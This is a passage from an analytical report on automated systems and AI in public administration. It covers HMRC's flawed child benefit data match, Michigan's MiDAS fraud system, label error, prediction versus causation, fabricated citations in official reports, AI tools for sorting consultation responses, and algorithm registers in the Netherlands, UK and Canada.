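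HMRC tried the match in 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. It investigated 4,183 matches and judged 2,245 of the claimants ineligible and 1,938 eligible. The match wrongly flagged only about 1% of the eligible families in the sample, but 46% of the investigated flags were wrong because few families had left. In its equality assessment, HMRC counted the eligible claimants it expected to trouble as a share of all recipients, which came to less than 1%, and thought the extra burden on them would be small.

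The travel data had known defects. Airlines send passenger details before departure, so a cancelled trip can look like a departure. The match covered only flights, so it missed the return of families who flew out and took the ferry home, and of people who flew from Northern Ireland and came back through Ireland across the land border. A long absence also does not settle where someone lives for benefit purposes, because some people, such as some of those working abroad for the government, remain eligible. The Home Office had told HMRC to treat the data only as a starting point for enquiries.

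During the trial, experienced staff made up for some of this by checking payroll records and dropping the cases of claimants who still had a job in the UK. These staff were not available in time for the national rollout in August 2025, so HMRC used temporary staff, decided the payroll check was too complicated for them, and moved it to the end of the process. The Home Office match also now went back five years instead of 12 months, which HMRC noticed only after the rollout began. Some of the supposed absences were from before the child was born.

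HMRC stopped each family's payments when it opened an enquiry, and gave the family a month to prove that it lived in the UK. It asked for documents including return tickets, which a family that never boarded its flight would not have. The Detail's *‘Disastrous’ anti-fraud scheme that wrongly cut child benefits to resume* mentions one family whose child had a seizure at the departure gate. For trips to most European countries, HMRC sent a 14-page letter with over 70 questions.

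By October HMRC had suspended 23,794 claims. As of April 2026 it had found 9,010 claimants (38%) ineligible and 8,829 (37%) eligible, and had cleared another 5,327 (22%) through a belated, simpler payroll check. The other 628 cases were still open. The eligible and payroll-cleared claimants, about 59% of the total, had lost their payments at least for a while, although HMRC had not established any reason to stop them. An early HMRC letter had confirmed only 3,673 claimants as eligible, according to The Detail's *63% of parents wrongly targeted in HMRC child benefit fraud crackdown*.

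Even the final counts are uncertain. HMRC ended payments to people who did not reply, and the published outcomes don't separate them from people shown to have emigrated. On the other hand, from late October HMRC let claimants confirm their eligibility by telephone without documents, so some of those it cleared may have emigrated. HMRC thinks this change is why the ineligible share of matches fell from 54% in the trial to 38% in the rollout.

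### MiDAS

While HMRC mostly checked whether someone still lived in the country, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to decide whether people had lied. Carr (2024), in *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled*, reports that the agency owed the federal government $3.8 billion after the 2008 recession and that, according to state auditors, it may have missed millions in overpayments. The agency responded with the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which went live in October 2013. One contractor recommended automation partly to overcome staff's reluctance to make fraud findings, which they considered too punitive.

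The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motion to Certify Class* explains that MiDAS compared benefit payments with the wages employers reported for each quarter. If an employer gave no weekly breakdown, the software divided the total equally over 13 weeks. Suppose a woman earned $6,500 in the first five weeks of a quarter, lost her job, and claimed benefits for the other eight. MiDAS would credit her with $500 in every week, so she would seem to have worked throughout her claim. Australia's Robodebt scheme averaged incomes in much the same way.

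MiDAS then sent her a questionnaire, which asked whether she had intentionally given false information and why she believed she was entitled to benefits. If she ticked "I needed the money" for the second question, the software found intentional fraud, even if she had answered "no" to the first. If she did not reply within 10 days online, or 14 by post, it found intentional fraud by default.

Failing to answer a questionnaire is evidence of fraud only if dishonest claimants are more likely to do it than honest ones, and it is weak evidence if the difference is small. If 60% of dishonest claimants and 50% of honest ones don't answer, a missing answer multiplies the odds of fraud by 60/50, or 1.2. That raises a 10% chance of fraud to about 12%.

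Honest people could have many reasons for not answering. MiDAS covered six years of past claims, so questionnaires went to people who had long since stopped claiming. Those who had chosen paperless contact got a generic email that did not mention fraud, and the agency kept posting letters to addresses that had already returned its mail. Others were easier to reach. Patti Jo Cahoo, the lead plaintiff, said she had not known of the questionnaire, but someone had opened her online account 22 times between its arrival and the fraud finding. The agency charged her $7,095 for the supposed overpayment, plus a $28,380 penalty.

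The 93% error rate usually quoted for MiDAS comes from the agency's own review of 22,427 cases, reported in FOX 17's *State overturns thousands of unemployment fraud cases, repays millions* (2016), not from an outside audit. The state's Auditor General published a similar-looking figure, that judges had upheld the agency in only 8% of misrepresentation cases (FOX 17, 2016). But that figure covers only cases that reached a judge, and people with a good defence are presumably more likely to appeal.

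*Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Talent Investment Agency, 2017) gives a better figure, covering 62,784 fraud findings that nobody had appealed. The agency reversed 85% of the 40,195 that the computer had decided and 44% of the 22,589 that it had passed to an investigator, or about 70% overall. The gap suggests that investigators helped, although the two groups of cases may have differed to begin with. Their help was limited, since staff who decided fraud cases could be applying the same decision rules as the software.

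A reversal did not always mean the person owed nothing. According to the agency, most of the people it cleared had received money they were not entitled to but had not intended to commit fraud. Wage records don't show intent, and the software had no way to determine it. For other people, it is unclear whether they were overpaid at all. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of the reversals in one batch to averaged quarterly wages. The agency cancelled those findings unless the employer supplied weekly figures, which the agency often couldn't get. It also overturned every fraud finding based on an unanswered questionnaire.

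Missing data made things worse. Records described in Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate* point to a faulty data import, which meant MiDAS often accused people without all the information it needed.

The agency stopped automatic fraud findings in August 2015. Two years later it was refunding $20.8 million, and the state had dropped criminal charges against 186 people, according to the Associated Press' *Michigan reverses 70% of unemployment fraud cases* (2017). By then the state had taken wages and tax refunds, and some people had lost their homes or gone bankrupt. A separate class action ended in January 2024, almost nine years after it began, when a judge approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,200 people, as Bridge Michigan reported. The average was $6,250 per person before any legal fees.

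### Errors in training labels

People wrote MiDAS's decision rules by hand. A machine learning system would instead have learned its rules from past cases, each labelled with its outcome, such as "fraud" or "no fraud". Label error is a mismatch between that label and the truth. A model trained on MiDAS's findings would have learned to predict who gets a fraud finding rather than who commits fraud.

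Suppose 10,000 claimants have lived at the same address for years and 10,000 move often, and 200 people in each group (2%) commit fraud. The agency labels all 400 correctly, but it also labels 6% of the honest movers, or 588 people, as fraudsters because they missed a letter. A model trained on these labels will estimate the risk of fraud at 2% for settled claimants and 7.9% for movers, though the true rate is 2% for both.

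The usual test of a model would not reveal the problem. Developers hold back some past cases and check how well the model predicts their labels, but those labels contain the same mistake, so the model scores well. Adding more cases like these only makes the model's predictions more confident. Mistakes that affected movers and non-movers equally would do less damage, since they would make fraudsters harder to tell from honest people without making movers seem more likely to commit fraud.

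Labels also depend on the procedure that produced them. A parent who could not find the right documents might count as ineligible in HMRC's 2024 trial but as eligible in the 2025 rollout, where a phone call was enough. Agencies also usually have labels only for people they chose to investigate, which is a problem for models trained on past investigations, such as Amsterdam's welfare model. HMRC drew its trial sample at random but investigated only the claimants whom the travel data flagged, so it cannot tell how many emigrants the match missed. To find out, it would have to investigate some unflagged families too, which would be intrusive.

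### The case for matching, and the safeguards

Agencies match data because improper payments lose them money and the checks are cheap. HMRC estimates that it overpays 270 million pounds of Child Benefit a year, or 2% of spending. It put the gross savings from the 2025 rollout at 60 million pounds, despite its problems. The obvious alternative is to make all 6.9 million families reconfirm their eligibility periodically, which HMRC argued would burden far more people. Too little checking also loses money. WKAR's *Final audit of unemployment agency finds ineligible payments, undercalculated penalties* (2023) reports that Michigan's agency paid more than 245 million dollars on ineligible claims between January 2020 and October 2022, including some from people in prison.

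HMRC forecast savings of £14 for every pound spent, when the Treasury usually expects at least £3. That ratio includes the agency's costs but not the claimants', so a scheme can look like excellent value even if more than half of the people it suspends are eligible.

The simplest safeguard is to ask claimants before stopping their payments. Since March 2026, HMRC has given them at least a month to reply before it suspends anything. At 2026–27 rates, paying all 9,010 ineligible families for an extra month, assuming each had the average number of children, would cost roughly £1.5 million. That is a fortieth of what the rollout saved, and HMRC could recover some of it.

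Checking a second source before contacting anyone also helps, provided its errors are unrelated to those of the first. Payroll records are fairly independent of travel records, because an employer's return doesn't depend on what an airline recorded. If HMRC had run its simplified payroll check at the start of the 2025 rollout, 5,327 families would have kept their payments. But 8,829 of the remaining 18,467 (48%) were eligible people whom the check would have missed, partly because payroll records don't cover the self-employed. HMRC has since restored the check, added ferry and rail data, and dropped Northern Ireland claimants who travelled to Ireland from its inquiries.

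It is too early to tell how well the whole package works. HMRC restarted with only 50 new cases a week, rising to 100 in late April. It had also measured compliance much more closely than claimants' experience, and could not tell the auditors the average time it had taken to restore a wrongly suspended payment. There is even less evidence from Michigan. Briscoe (2026), in *Michigan rolls out new unemployment system*, reports that the state replaced its old system only in November 2026. The new one is meant to automate routine claims and leave staff more time for complicated ones.

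An agency could set an error-rate threshold in advance, for example by ruling out automatic suspension of payments unless 95% of flags proved right in a trial. HMRC's match would have failed that test, because 39% of the enquiries HMRC opened in the trial concerned eligible people, even after the payroll check. HMRC set no such threshold, and the National Audit Office has told it to state how much risk it will accept. HMRC also changed both the checks and the time window after its trial. An agency would have to measure the error rate again after each such change, because the trial result may no longer apply.

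Data standards (common definitions, formats and rules for measuring errors) deal with problems nearer their source. *Responsible AI Adoption in the Public Sector* (Nikiforova, Lnenicka and colleagues, 2025) lists poor data quality among 13 obstacles to responsible government AI, based on a review of 43 studies and consultation with 21 experts. This shows that specialists see a problem, but not how much a standard reduces wrongful decisions. Under the UK government's Data Quality Framework, in place since 2020, departments are supposed to anticipate changes that affect quality, but HMRC still overlooked the change from 12 months to five years. A required format could have done more good in Michigan. If employers had been required to report wages by the week, the agency would not have needed to average them.

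## The quality of evidence when AI informs policy

An agency with perfect records can still adopt a policy that doesn't work. If every wage report in Michigan had been accurate to the week, the state could have worked out whom it had overpaid, but not whether heavier penalties discourage fraud. To learn that, it would need to compare claimants who faced different penalties, or consult research that has done so.

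Officials now use AI at most steps of this work, and each step has its own typical failure.

| Step | What the AI does | Typical failure |
|---|---|---|
| Searching and summarising research | Finds studies and condenses them | Invents a study, misstates a real one or misses one that matters |
| Sorting consultation responses | Groups replies into themes and counts them | Loses a view that few people hold |
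| Forecasting | Projects past data forward | Goes wrong when the policy changes the behaviour behind the data |
| Simulating a policy | Lets software "people" react to a new rule | Gives a precise answer that depends on the programmers' assumptions |
| Drafting | Writes the briefing or the policy paper | Supplies fluent reasons for a conclusion that nobody tested |

A mistake at one step carries into the next. If a search misses the one trial that found harm, the summary and the draft will leave it out too, and the minister who reads the draft will have no sign that anything is missing.

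### Prediction and causation

Most machine learning models predict outcomes, whereas policymakers usually want to know what an action would change. Suppose that half of a country's jobseekers own a car, and that 60% of car owners find work within six months, compared with 40% of the others. The employment service runs a voluntary course that has no effect on whether people find work. Because the course is held on the edge of town, 80% of the car owners attend but only 20% of the others do. As a result, 56% of those who attend find work (0.8 × 60% + 0.2 × 40%), compared with 44% of those who don't.

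A model trained on these records will predict well, because people who attend really do have better odds. But a minister who takes the 12-point gap for the effect of the course, and makes it compulsory, will pay for many more places and find that 50% of jobseekers get work, exactly as before. Statisticians write the two quantities differently:

$$P(\text{job}\mid\text{attends})=0.56\qquad P(\text{job}\mid do(\text{attends}))=0.50$$

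The *do* means that somebody sets attendance instead of observing it. More data of the same kind would only estimate the 0.56 more precisely. To find the 0.50, the service would have to assign places by lottery, or record who owns a car and compare owners with owners and non-owners with non-owners.

Sometimes prediction is enough. Jon Kleinberg, Jens Ludwig, Sendhil Mullainathan and a colleague explained when in *Prediction Policy Problems* (2015). Someone who considers paying for a rain dance needs to know whether dancing causes rain. Someone who considers taking an umbrella only needs to know how likely rain is. If *X* is the action, *Y* the outcome and *π* the payoff, then

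$$\frac{d\pi}{dX}=\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial X}+\frac{\partial \pi}{\partial Y}\cdot\frac{\partial Y}{\partial X}$$

The last factor, how the outcome responds to the action, is the causal part. It is zero for the umbrella, because carrying one does not affect whether it rains. Only the direct benefit of carrying one remains, and that depends on whether it rains, so a forecast is enough to make the decision.

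Their main example was hip and knee replacement among older Americans. The operation brings months of pain and rehabilitation before it helps, so a patient who soon dies of something else gets little benefit. In their data, 4.2% of patients died between one and twelve months after surgery. A model that identifies such patients beforehand could help doctors avoid futile operations, even if nobody knows what would have kept those patients alive. Alberta's wildfire forecasts are also of the umbrella kind, since stationing a crew doesn't change the weather.

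In child protection, a model may correctly identify the families in which a child is most at risk, but deciding what a caseworker should do for them is a causal question. Moon, Tamura and colleagues (2026), in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services*, report from earlier research that an accurate prediction may not improve a service when good foster homes and housing are scarce. They favour using agencies' data to help caseworkers decide what to do, rather than to rank clients by risk.

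One way to estimate a policy's effects is to simulate both the policy and the people it affects. In 2020 the software company Salesforce built the "AI Economist", in which simulated workers with different skills earn money and learn to avoid tax while a simulated policymaker adjusts the rates. ETHOS Digital's *AI in Government* (2025), from Singapore's Civil Service College, reports that the resulting tax scheme improved the trade-off between equality and productivity by 16% over established ones. Salesforce then ran 125 games with more than 100 people in the United States, and the outcomes matched the simulation. This supports the model, but people may behave differently in a game than when they decide whether to take a second job. Salesforce seems to have understood this, as it listed the model's assumptions and limits and shared the code only with users who identified themselves.

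### Invented references

An academic reference has a regular form: surnames, a year, a title and a journal. A large language model produces likely text, so it can produce a plausible reference to a paper that does not exist, which people usually call a hallucination.

The best-known official case is the "Make America Healthy Again" report on children's health, which the Trump administration released in May 2025. Reporters at NOTUS found that some of the studies it cited did not exist. One supposed author told them she had not written the paper listed under her name. According to iAfrica, The Washington Post then found the marker "oaicite" in some of the web addresses, which suggests that somebody had copied them from ChatGPT. The White House blamed formatting and posted a corrected version.

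Two months later, the Australian government published a 237-page report by the consulting firm Deloitte on its welfare compliance system. The report cost the government about 290,000 US dollars. Christopher Rudge, an academic at the University of Sydney, noticed that it cited works that did not exist. According to Fortune (2025), it also contained an invented quotation from a federal court judgment. Deloitte admitted in a revised version that it had used generative AI, and repaid the last instalment of its fee. The department said the recommendations stood. If so, either the remaining sources were enough to support them, or they had never been based on the references. Fortune later reported fabricated research in a Deloitte health report for the Canadian province of Newfoundland and Labrador.

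International bodies have also published reports with faulty references. Retraction Watch's *World Bank report ‘removed for review’ of nonexistent references* (2025) describes how the bank took down a report, which had been downloaded 133 times, after Retraction Watch asked about its sources. CISAC's *The Next National Security Challenge Is Research Integrity*, from a research centre at Stanford University, cites a count of 26 incorrect footnotes out of 492 in a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, which later corrected some of the links.

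In April 2026 South Africa published a draft national policy on AI. News24 found that several journals cited in the draft did not exist, and the civil rights group Article One counted at least six invented sources among 67. The Next Web reports that the communications minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft on 27 April and promised consequences for those who drafted and checked it. Scroll.in calls this the first time a government has withdrawn a document over AI hallucinations.

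A US case may be more serious because it concerns a policy rather than a draft. Crosscheck's *The Footnotes Were the New Part* (2026) reports that a federal judge found the health department had supported its teen pregnancy policy with nonexistent citations where the law required evidence. Crosscheck is a small site, and its account needs to be checked against the judgment.

Outsiders (reporters, an academic and a campaign group) exposed most of these faults. That doesn't show how often official checks fail, because the faults those checks catch don't make the news. These faults were also easy to detect, since anyone with a search engine can establish that a paper does not exist. Detecting that a summary misstates a real paper may take a specialist an hour's reading.

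### AI-assisted evidence reviews

Purpose-built tools with a fixed method have done much better. A systematic review looks for every study on a question by following a written procedure, and usually two people screen each study and extract its data. Christian Cao and colleagues tested otto-SR, a tool that does this work, in *Automation of Systematic Reviews with Large Language Models* (2025). In screening, otto-SR kept 96.7% of the relevant studies, compared with 81.7% for the human pairs. It extracted 93.1% of the data correctly, compared with 79.7% for the humans. It also redid 12 medical reviews in two days, which the researchers estimated would have taken about 12 years of human work.

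Most medical trials report their results in a fairly standard form. Studies of housing or policing use more varied outcome measures, and many evaluations are unpublished, so these figures may not apply to those fields. In a 2025 UK comparison, the Behavioural Insights Team had one researcher do a policy review with AI and another do it without. The AI-assisted review took about a quarter less time, but with only one person on each side, the difference could be due to the researchers rather than the AI.

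Material that calls for professional judgement is even harder for AI to analyse. Moon and colleagues ran language models on the case notes of a Canadian child welfare agency. The models could help track whether families were meeting written goals, but they missed developments that a trained social worker would have to interpret.

### Consult and the sorting of public responses

The UK government runs 500 to 600 public consultations a year, and some draw more than 100,000 responses. Its Incubator for AI, an in-house team of engineers, built a tool called Consult to sort the responses. A language model reads all the replies to a question and proposes a list of themes. Officials edit and approve the list, and the model then assigns each reply to one or more themes.

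Evaluators compare the tool's assignments with a person's by means of the F1 score. Precision *P* is the share of the tool's themes that the person also chose, and recall *R* is the share of the person's themes that the tool found. Then

$$F_1=\frac{2PR}{P+R}$$

If an official assigns themes A and C to a reply and the tool assigns only A, precision is 1, recall is 0.5 and F1 is 0.67. Full agreement gives an F1 of 1.

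*Consult Evaluation* (Makinson, Lowe and colleagues, 2025) describes the first live test, on a Scottish consultation about cosmetic procedures such as lip fillers. Officials checked every theme the AI assigned and left 60% of replies unchanged. The average F1 was 0.76, and the median check took 23 seconds. Perfect agreement would be an unreasonable target, since two people in an earlier test chose identical themes only 62% of the time.

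The evaluators put more weight on the ranking of themes than on exact counts, and found that Consult's ranking differed little from the officials'. That is true on average, but on one question Consult ranked theme A first, with 318 replies to theme B's 277, while the officials ranked B first, with 329 replies to A's 250. A minister who asked for the public's main concern on that question would have got a different answer from Consult than from the officials.

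A much larger test, Incubator for AI's *Consult Evaluation* (2025), used 125 reviewers and covered 87,738 replies to a consultation on health and disability benefits. Agreement between Consult and a single reviewer scored 0.816, compared with 0.710 between two reviewers. The evaluation concluded that Consult was at least as good as a human process.

That doesn't quite follow, because every reviewer started from Consult's answer and changed what looked wrong. When two editors separately correct the same draft, each copy will usually be closer to the draft than to the other copy. Reviewers changed 27% of Consult's assignments. If two of them did so independently, both would leave only 0.73 × 0.73 = 53% of replies alone. The result is still evidence against glaring errors, since two reviewers would have corrected those in the same way and ended up closer to each other than to Consult.

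Hiding the tool's answer from the reviewers avoids this problem. The Department for Transport's *AI Consultation Analysis Tool (CAT) v1.0 Evaluation* (2025) tested a similar tool both ways. CAT scored 0.75 against people who had worked independently and 0.93 against people who corrected its output. The two tests used different consultations, so reviewers sticking to the first answer they saw doesn't explain the whole gap. Still, 0.75 is the better guide to how the tool performs alone. According to DSIT, the UK's technology department, Consult ran on GPT-4o, which OpenAI released in 2024, and newer models may well do better.

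Using AI to analyse consultation responses saves a lot of time, but only on part of the job. *Ground-breaking use of AI saves taxpayers’ money and delivers greater government efficiency*, a UK government press release, reports that Consult sorted over 50,000 responses to a review of the water industry in about two hours for £240, after which experts spent 22 hours checking. The Department for Transport estimates that CAT saves 50–70% of the whole cost of responding to a medium-sized consultation. In local planning, MHCLG's *Stress-testing an AI tool to explore its potential for faster local plans* (2026) reports that a tool called PlanAI summarised three consultations in 16 minutes instead of 18.5 hours. But MHCLG's *Using AI to support faster local plan consultation analysis* (2026) reports that when other councils tried it, some needed two or three weeks to redact replies, format data and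 rerun the tool.

Minority views are the most likely to be missed. In the independent test, CAT found 124 of the 165 themes that people had found, or 75%. Officials are supposed to catch the rest by reading a random sample of replies. If a share *p* of respondents holds a view, a sample of *n* replies misses it with probability $(1-p)^n$. A sample of 100 replies therefore has a 0.6% chance of missing a view held by 5% of respondents, a 37% chance of missing one held by 1%, and a 90% chance of missing one held by 0.1%. In a consultation with 50,000 replies, 0.1% is 50 people, and they may be the only ones who noticed that a rule would ban the equipment they use.

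CAT therefore also lists "golden insights", rare points that matter for the policy. In live use, it had already found 90% of the insights on the officials' final lists, but officials built those lists from CAT's, so this is weak evidence of what both missed. In Scotland, officials marked 793 replies as containing something outside the approved themes, while Consult marked 47. Some of the officials' marks were mistakes. Reviewers had also cut too much from Consult's original list of themes, which they later thought had covered most of the missing points. The test on disability benefits excluded themes with under 5% of replies from its ranking comparison, but it found that Consult performed about equally well for disabled and non-disabled respondents.

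Organised campaigns cause a different problem. On replies submitted through a campaign website, Consult first scored only 0.42 to 0.46, while two people compared with each other scored 0.48. Consult scored 0.86 in a second round, and the evaluation does not explain the increase. Even perfect sorting would not settle whether 10,000 copies of one letter should count as 10,000 views or one. The Department for Transport notes that respondents are self-selected, so the count does not measure public opinion, and in its guidance it prefers phrases such as "a dominant view was" to percentages. Campaigners can now also use a language model to write 10,000 different letters, which would make a campaign harder to recognise.

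### Does AI make policy more evidence-based?

The case for these tools rests on four premises:

1. Governments use too little evidence because officials lack the time to find and read it.
2. AI does this work much faster and about as well.
3. The evidence it handles answers the policymaker's question.
4. Officials and ministers act on what they learn.

Time is one constraint on using evidence in policy. The Department for Transport says that analysing consultation replies by hand typically uses more than half of a consultation's budget and can take months. But a faster summary won't make a minister drop a promised policy, and in some fields nobody has done the relevant studies.

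The claim about speed and accuracy is best supported for screening studies and sorting replies, where evaluators have counted the errors. It has much less support in the more common case where an official asks a chatbot what the research says, with no agreed method and no second person to check the answer.

How well the evidence fits the question varies a great deal. Replies to the Scottish consultation can reveal what clinics and customers fear, and sometimes a fact that officials didn't know, but not whether a licensing rule would reduce injuries. Finding that out requires comparing places or periods with and without such a rule. Because AI processes text cheaply, there is some risk that officials will rely on text instead of trials that take three years.

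The evidence is weakest on how officials use the results. Scottish officials said that Consult left them more time to think about what the replies meant. This is encouraging, but the evaluations measured agreement and time, not whether the resulting policy was better. According to the press release on the water review, Consult helped speed up the decision to abolish Ofwat, the water regulator, but a faster decision, even if welcome, may not be better supported.

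The argument therefore holds where the right studies exist and the main obstacle was reading them. In other cases, AI mostly makes it easier for a policy to look evidence-based.

### Rules on checking and disclosure

English courts have long required public bodies to consider consultation replies conscientiously before they decide. DSIT's public record of Consult, an AI tool that reviews consultation responses, acknowledges legal concerns about using AI while ensuring that someone properly reads and considers every response. Governments differ on whether staff read them all. The UK's *Government-built “Humphrey” AI tool reviews responses to consultation for first time* announced in May 2025 that Consult would soon handle major consultations without officials reviewing each reply, although they would still check the themes and the sorting. OECD's *AI Consultation Summary* (2026) describes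 a consultation on high-risk AI in which staff used similar tools but still read every response. The issue will soon affect many more respondents, since the UK's guidance page *Consult* (2026) sets out plans for a full rollout across government in 2027.

Greater Cambridge, which helped to develop PlanAI, lets respondents opt out of AI summaries and have officials analyse their replies by hand. About 5% did so in its latest local plan consultation. People who comment online can also see an AI summary of their comment and amend it before it reaches the councils. This is a good check, because the commenter is best placed to notice errors in the summary.

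The Independent Water Commission disclosed in its interim report that an AI tool had helped to identify themes, and that the commission had evaluated the tool's output. Deloitte did not tell Australian readers that it had used AI until after Rudge had found the errors. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency publishes model clauses that departments can put in contracts to control a supplier's use of AI. The UK Treasury's guidance on government analysis, the *Aqua Book* (2015), requires checks in proportion to what is at stake, whatever tool the analyst used.

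Opening every reference would have caught the invented ones, which disclosure alone would not have done. At ten minutes each, checking South Africa's 67 sources would have taken about 11 hours, and ENISA's 492 footnotes about 82 hours. Software can check that each paper exists, leaving an official to read it and judge whether it supports the sentence that cites it.

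## Transparency: what the public can find out

"Transparency" can mean at least four things. A public body can tell the public that it uses a system, explain how the system works in general, give someone the reasons for the decision in their own case, or let outsiders inspect the code and data.

A public body can disclose that it uses a system, how the system works, why a particular decision was made, or the system's code and data, and it can disclose any one of these without the others. Suppose a city uses software to check housing benefit claims and refuses a bus driver's claim. If the city says on its website only that "we use software to check claims", he knows the system exists but not how it works or why he was refused. If the supplier explains the method in a brochure but the city never discloses that it bought the product, he can learn how the software works without knowing that it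 was used on him. If the city writes to him that his savings of €9,000 exceed the limit of €7,000, he has a reason he can check against his bank statement, even if the letter doesn't mention software. If the city publishes the code and data of a large neural network under an obscure project name, programmers can inspect them, but nobody would know which office ran the network, how it weighed a claim, or why the driver was refused.

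The driver mostly needs the reasons for the decision. A journalist first has to learn that the system exists, and a researcher looking for bias needs data on many cases. In Michigan, a claimant who learned that MiDAS had counted her as working in a certain week could have disputed that, but she could not have learned from her own file that the software was averaging wages in thousands of other people's cases too.

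### Algorithm registers

An algorithm register is a public list in which an authority describes the automated systems it uses. It mostly provides the first two kinds of transparency. The Dutch government set up its Algorithm Register so that citizens, organisations and the media could check whether its algorithms follow the law.

The Dutch Algorithm Register had 109 entries when it opened in December 2022 and 291 in February 2024, according to Gemeente.nu's *Meerderheid gemeenten publiceert geen risico algoritmes* (2024). By 5 June 2026, the Algorithm Register's *Dashboard* (2026) showed 1,450. Municipalities supplied 61% of the entries in September 2025, according to Bits of Freedom (2025), a Dutch digital rights group.

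The total is a poor measure of how much people can find out about decisions that affect them. The dashboard counts 41 high-risk AI systems, 653 "impactful" algorithms and 757 "other" ones. The "other" group includes tools that black out names in documents before release, and at least two entries describe such a tool in the same words.

Publication is voluntary. The state secretary for the interior told parliament in *Brief van de Staatssecretaris van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties* (Ministerie van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties, 2025) that he did not yet favour a legal duty to register. He preferred to develop standards that auditors could check, and noted that ministries had promised to list their high-risk AI systems by the end of 2025.

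Nobody knows how many government algorithms are missing from the register. In December 2024 Open State Foundation (2024), which campaigns for open government, estimated that the register covered 2% of impactful government algorithms. The figure is rough because the total number of such algorithms is also an estimate, and the register has more than doubled in size since then. But the dashboard shows that Maastricht and Zwolle have joined without publishing anything, and that only 2 of 25 regional health services have published an entry. Readers can't tell whether the bodies without entries use no algorithms or haven't listed them.

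Dagblad010's *Dienst Toeslagen gebruikt nog bekritiseerd algoritme* (2026) reports that the Dutch benefits agency has used an unregistered algorithm since 2022 to find parents who may have to repay a lot of childcare benefit. The agency offers these parents a personal adviser, and more than 1,800 had accepted by June 2024. The purpose is to help, but the Netherlands Court of Audit warned in 2025 that staff who look for abuse could read the advisers' notes. Parents would want to know this before talking to an adviser, but without a register entry they have no obvious place to look it up.

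Many existing entries lack detail. Central government auditors examined 37 entries from ten national organisations, and Gemeente.nu's *Algoritmekader vaak papieren werkelijkheid, ingekochte algoritmes blinde vlek* (2026) summarises the results. The organisations had nearly always filled in the administrative fields correctly, but two thirds of the entries had nothing in the field for impact assessments (reviews of a system's possible harms). Outsiders could not follow a third of the entries. Under "considerations", the organisations listed almost only advantages. Five of the ten had no process for registering algorithms they had bought, and it wasn't always clear whether the developer or the user should register them.

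Amsterdam's entry for Smart Check, a model that picked out welfare applications for investigation, is much better than that. The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* lists the data that the model used, such as assets, income and earlier benefits. It describes how one employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third made the decision, and it links to a data protection assessment. A welfare applicant could learn a good deal from this. Even so, the city lists three advantages of the model and no drawbacks. The entry gives the status as "out of use" but still describes the 2023 pilot as if it were under way, so a reader can't learn why the city stopped. It contains no code either, although Amsterdam separately gave journalists access to the model. (The English version is a machine translation, which turns a welfare application into a "life support application".)

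The United Kingdom's Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard, introduced in 2021, is a template with a short plain-language description and a longer technical part. Since 2024, government policy, though not an Act of Parliament, has required central departments to complete it for tools that significantly influence decisions about the public or deal with the public directly. Departments were slow to comply. Parliament's Public Accounts Committee counted only 33 published records in January 2025, though the list has grown since. Departments can be candid in these records, as in the one for Consult, which describes its legal risks, but they can also leave out sensitive information, for example on security grounds.

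### What Canada's register omits

Canada published its first federal AI Register in November 2025. It covers 409 systems at 42 of the more than 200 departments and agencies. In *Bureaucratic Silences*, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) analysed every entry. They counted the answers in fields such as developer, status and intended user, then coded the descriptions by hand for what departments wrote about data, uncertainty, staff training, law and officials' discretion.

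About 86% of the systems are for government employees, and 21% use personal information. Departments did not specify the data for another 24%. In many descriptions, departments promised speed or a smaller workload without mentioning how the system could fail. They rarely explained how they train staff to interpret the output, or what an official should do when they disagree with it.

The border agency's name-matching tool flags travellers and goods that it rates as high-risk. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register, but its entry includes almost nothing about how officers review the flags. A traveller stopped because she shares a name with a suspect would want to know whether officers must act on a flag or may ignore it.

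Some of these gaps come from the form, because departments have to describe a system's capabilities, data sources and results, but there is no separate field for error rates or human review. Adding fields would help only up to a point. The Dutch form has one for impact assessments, but it was empty in most of the audited organisations' entries. Das and colleagues studied the entries rather than the systems, so they can't tell whether a department that doesn't mention training provides any. Their coding also involved judgement, and they did not calculate how often separate coders agreed.

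Immigration officers use Chinook when processing applications for visas, study permits and work permits, but the register does not list it under that name. The immigration department has said that Chinook, which is based on Microsoft Excel, contains no AI. If that is why it was left out, the department may have followed the rules, but an applicant still cannot learn from the register how software affected her refusal. A register of automated decision systems, whatever their technology, would avoid this problem.

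### What suppliers tell governments

An agency can't publish what its supplier hasn't told it. In the United States, the GovAI Coalition, a group of state and local governments, created an AI FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions for companies that want to sell to them. For *Disclosure or Marketing?*, Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues (2026) scored 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed 9 people from suppliers and 10 from public bodies. Two reviewers independently rated the answers on a three-point scale, then discussed their disagreements.

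Suppliers did best at explaining what their product was for, with 16 of the 39 getting top marks. On training data, 22 got the lowest score. One wrote only that it used "tens of thousands of images". Performance results were missing from 21 FactSheets, though 18 of those named a measure such as accuracy. None of the suppliers that reported results had tested their product on a public dataset, so a city could not compare two products or repeat a test.

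The interviews suggest several reasons. Suppliers assumed that anything they wrote would be available to competitors under public records laws, and some regarded their methods as their main advantage. Others had built their product on another company's model and did not know what data that company had used. The coalition also publishes many of the FactSheets in a searchable catalogue, which gives suppliers a reason to write them as advertising. One official was happy with that and wanted to hear how a product solved a problem rather than how it worked.

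Suppliers that volunteer for such a scheme are probably more open than average, so these results may make the industry look more open than it is. But the FactSheet is often the start of a conversation, and a company may reveal more in later meetings. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend that cities use it this way and judge quality through independent audits, pilots and their own tests. Private answers can help a city choose well, but residents learn nothing from them unless the city publishes what it learns.

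### The right to reasons

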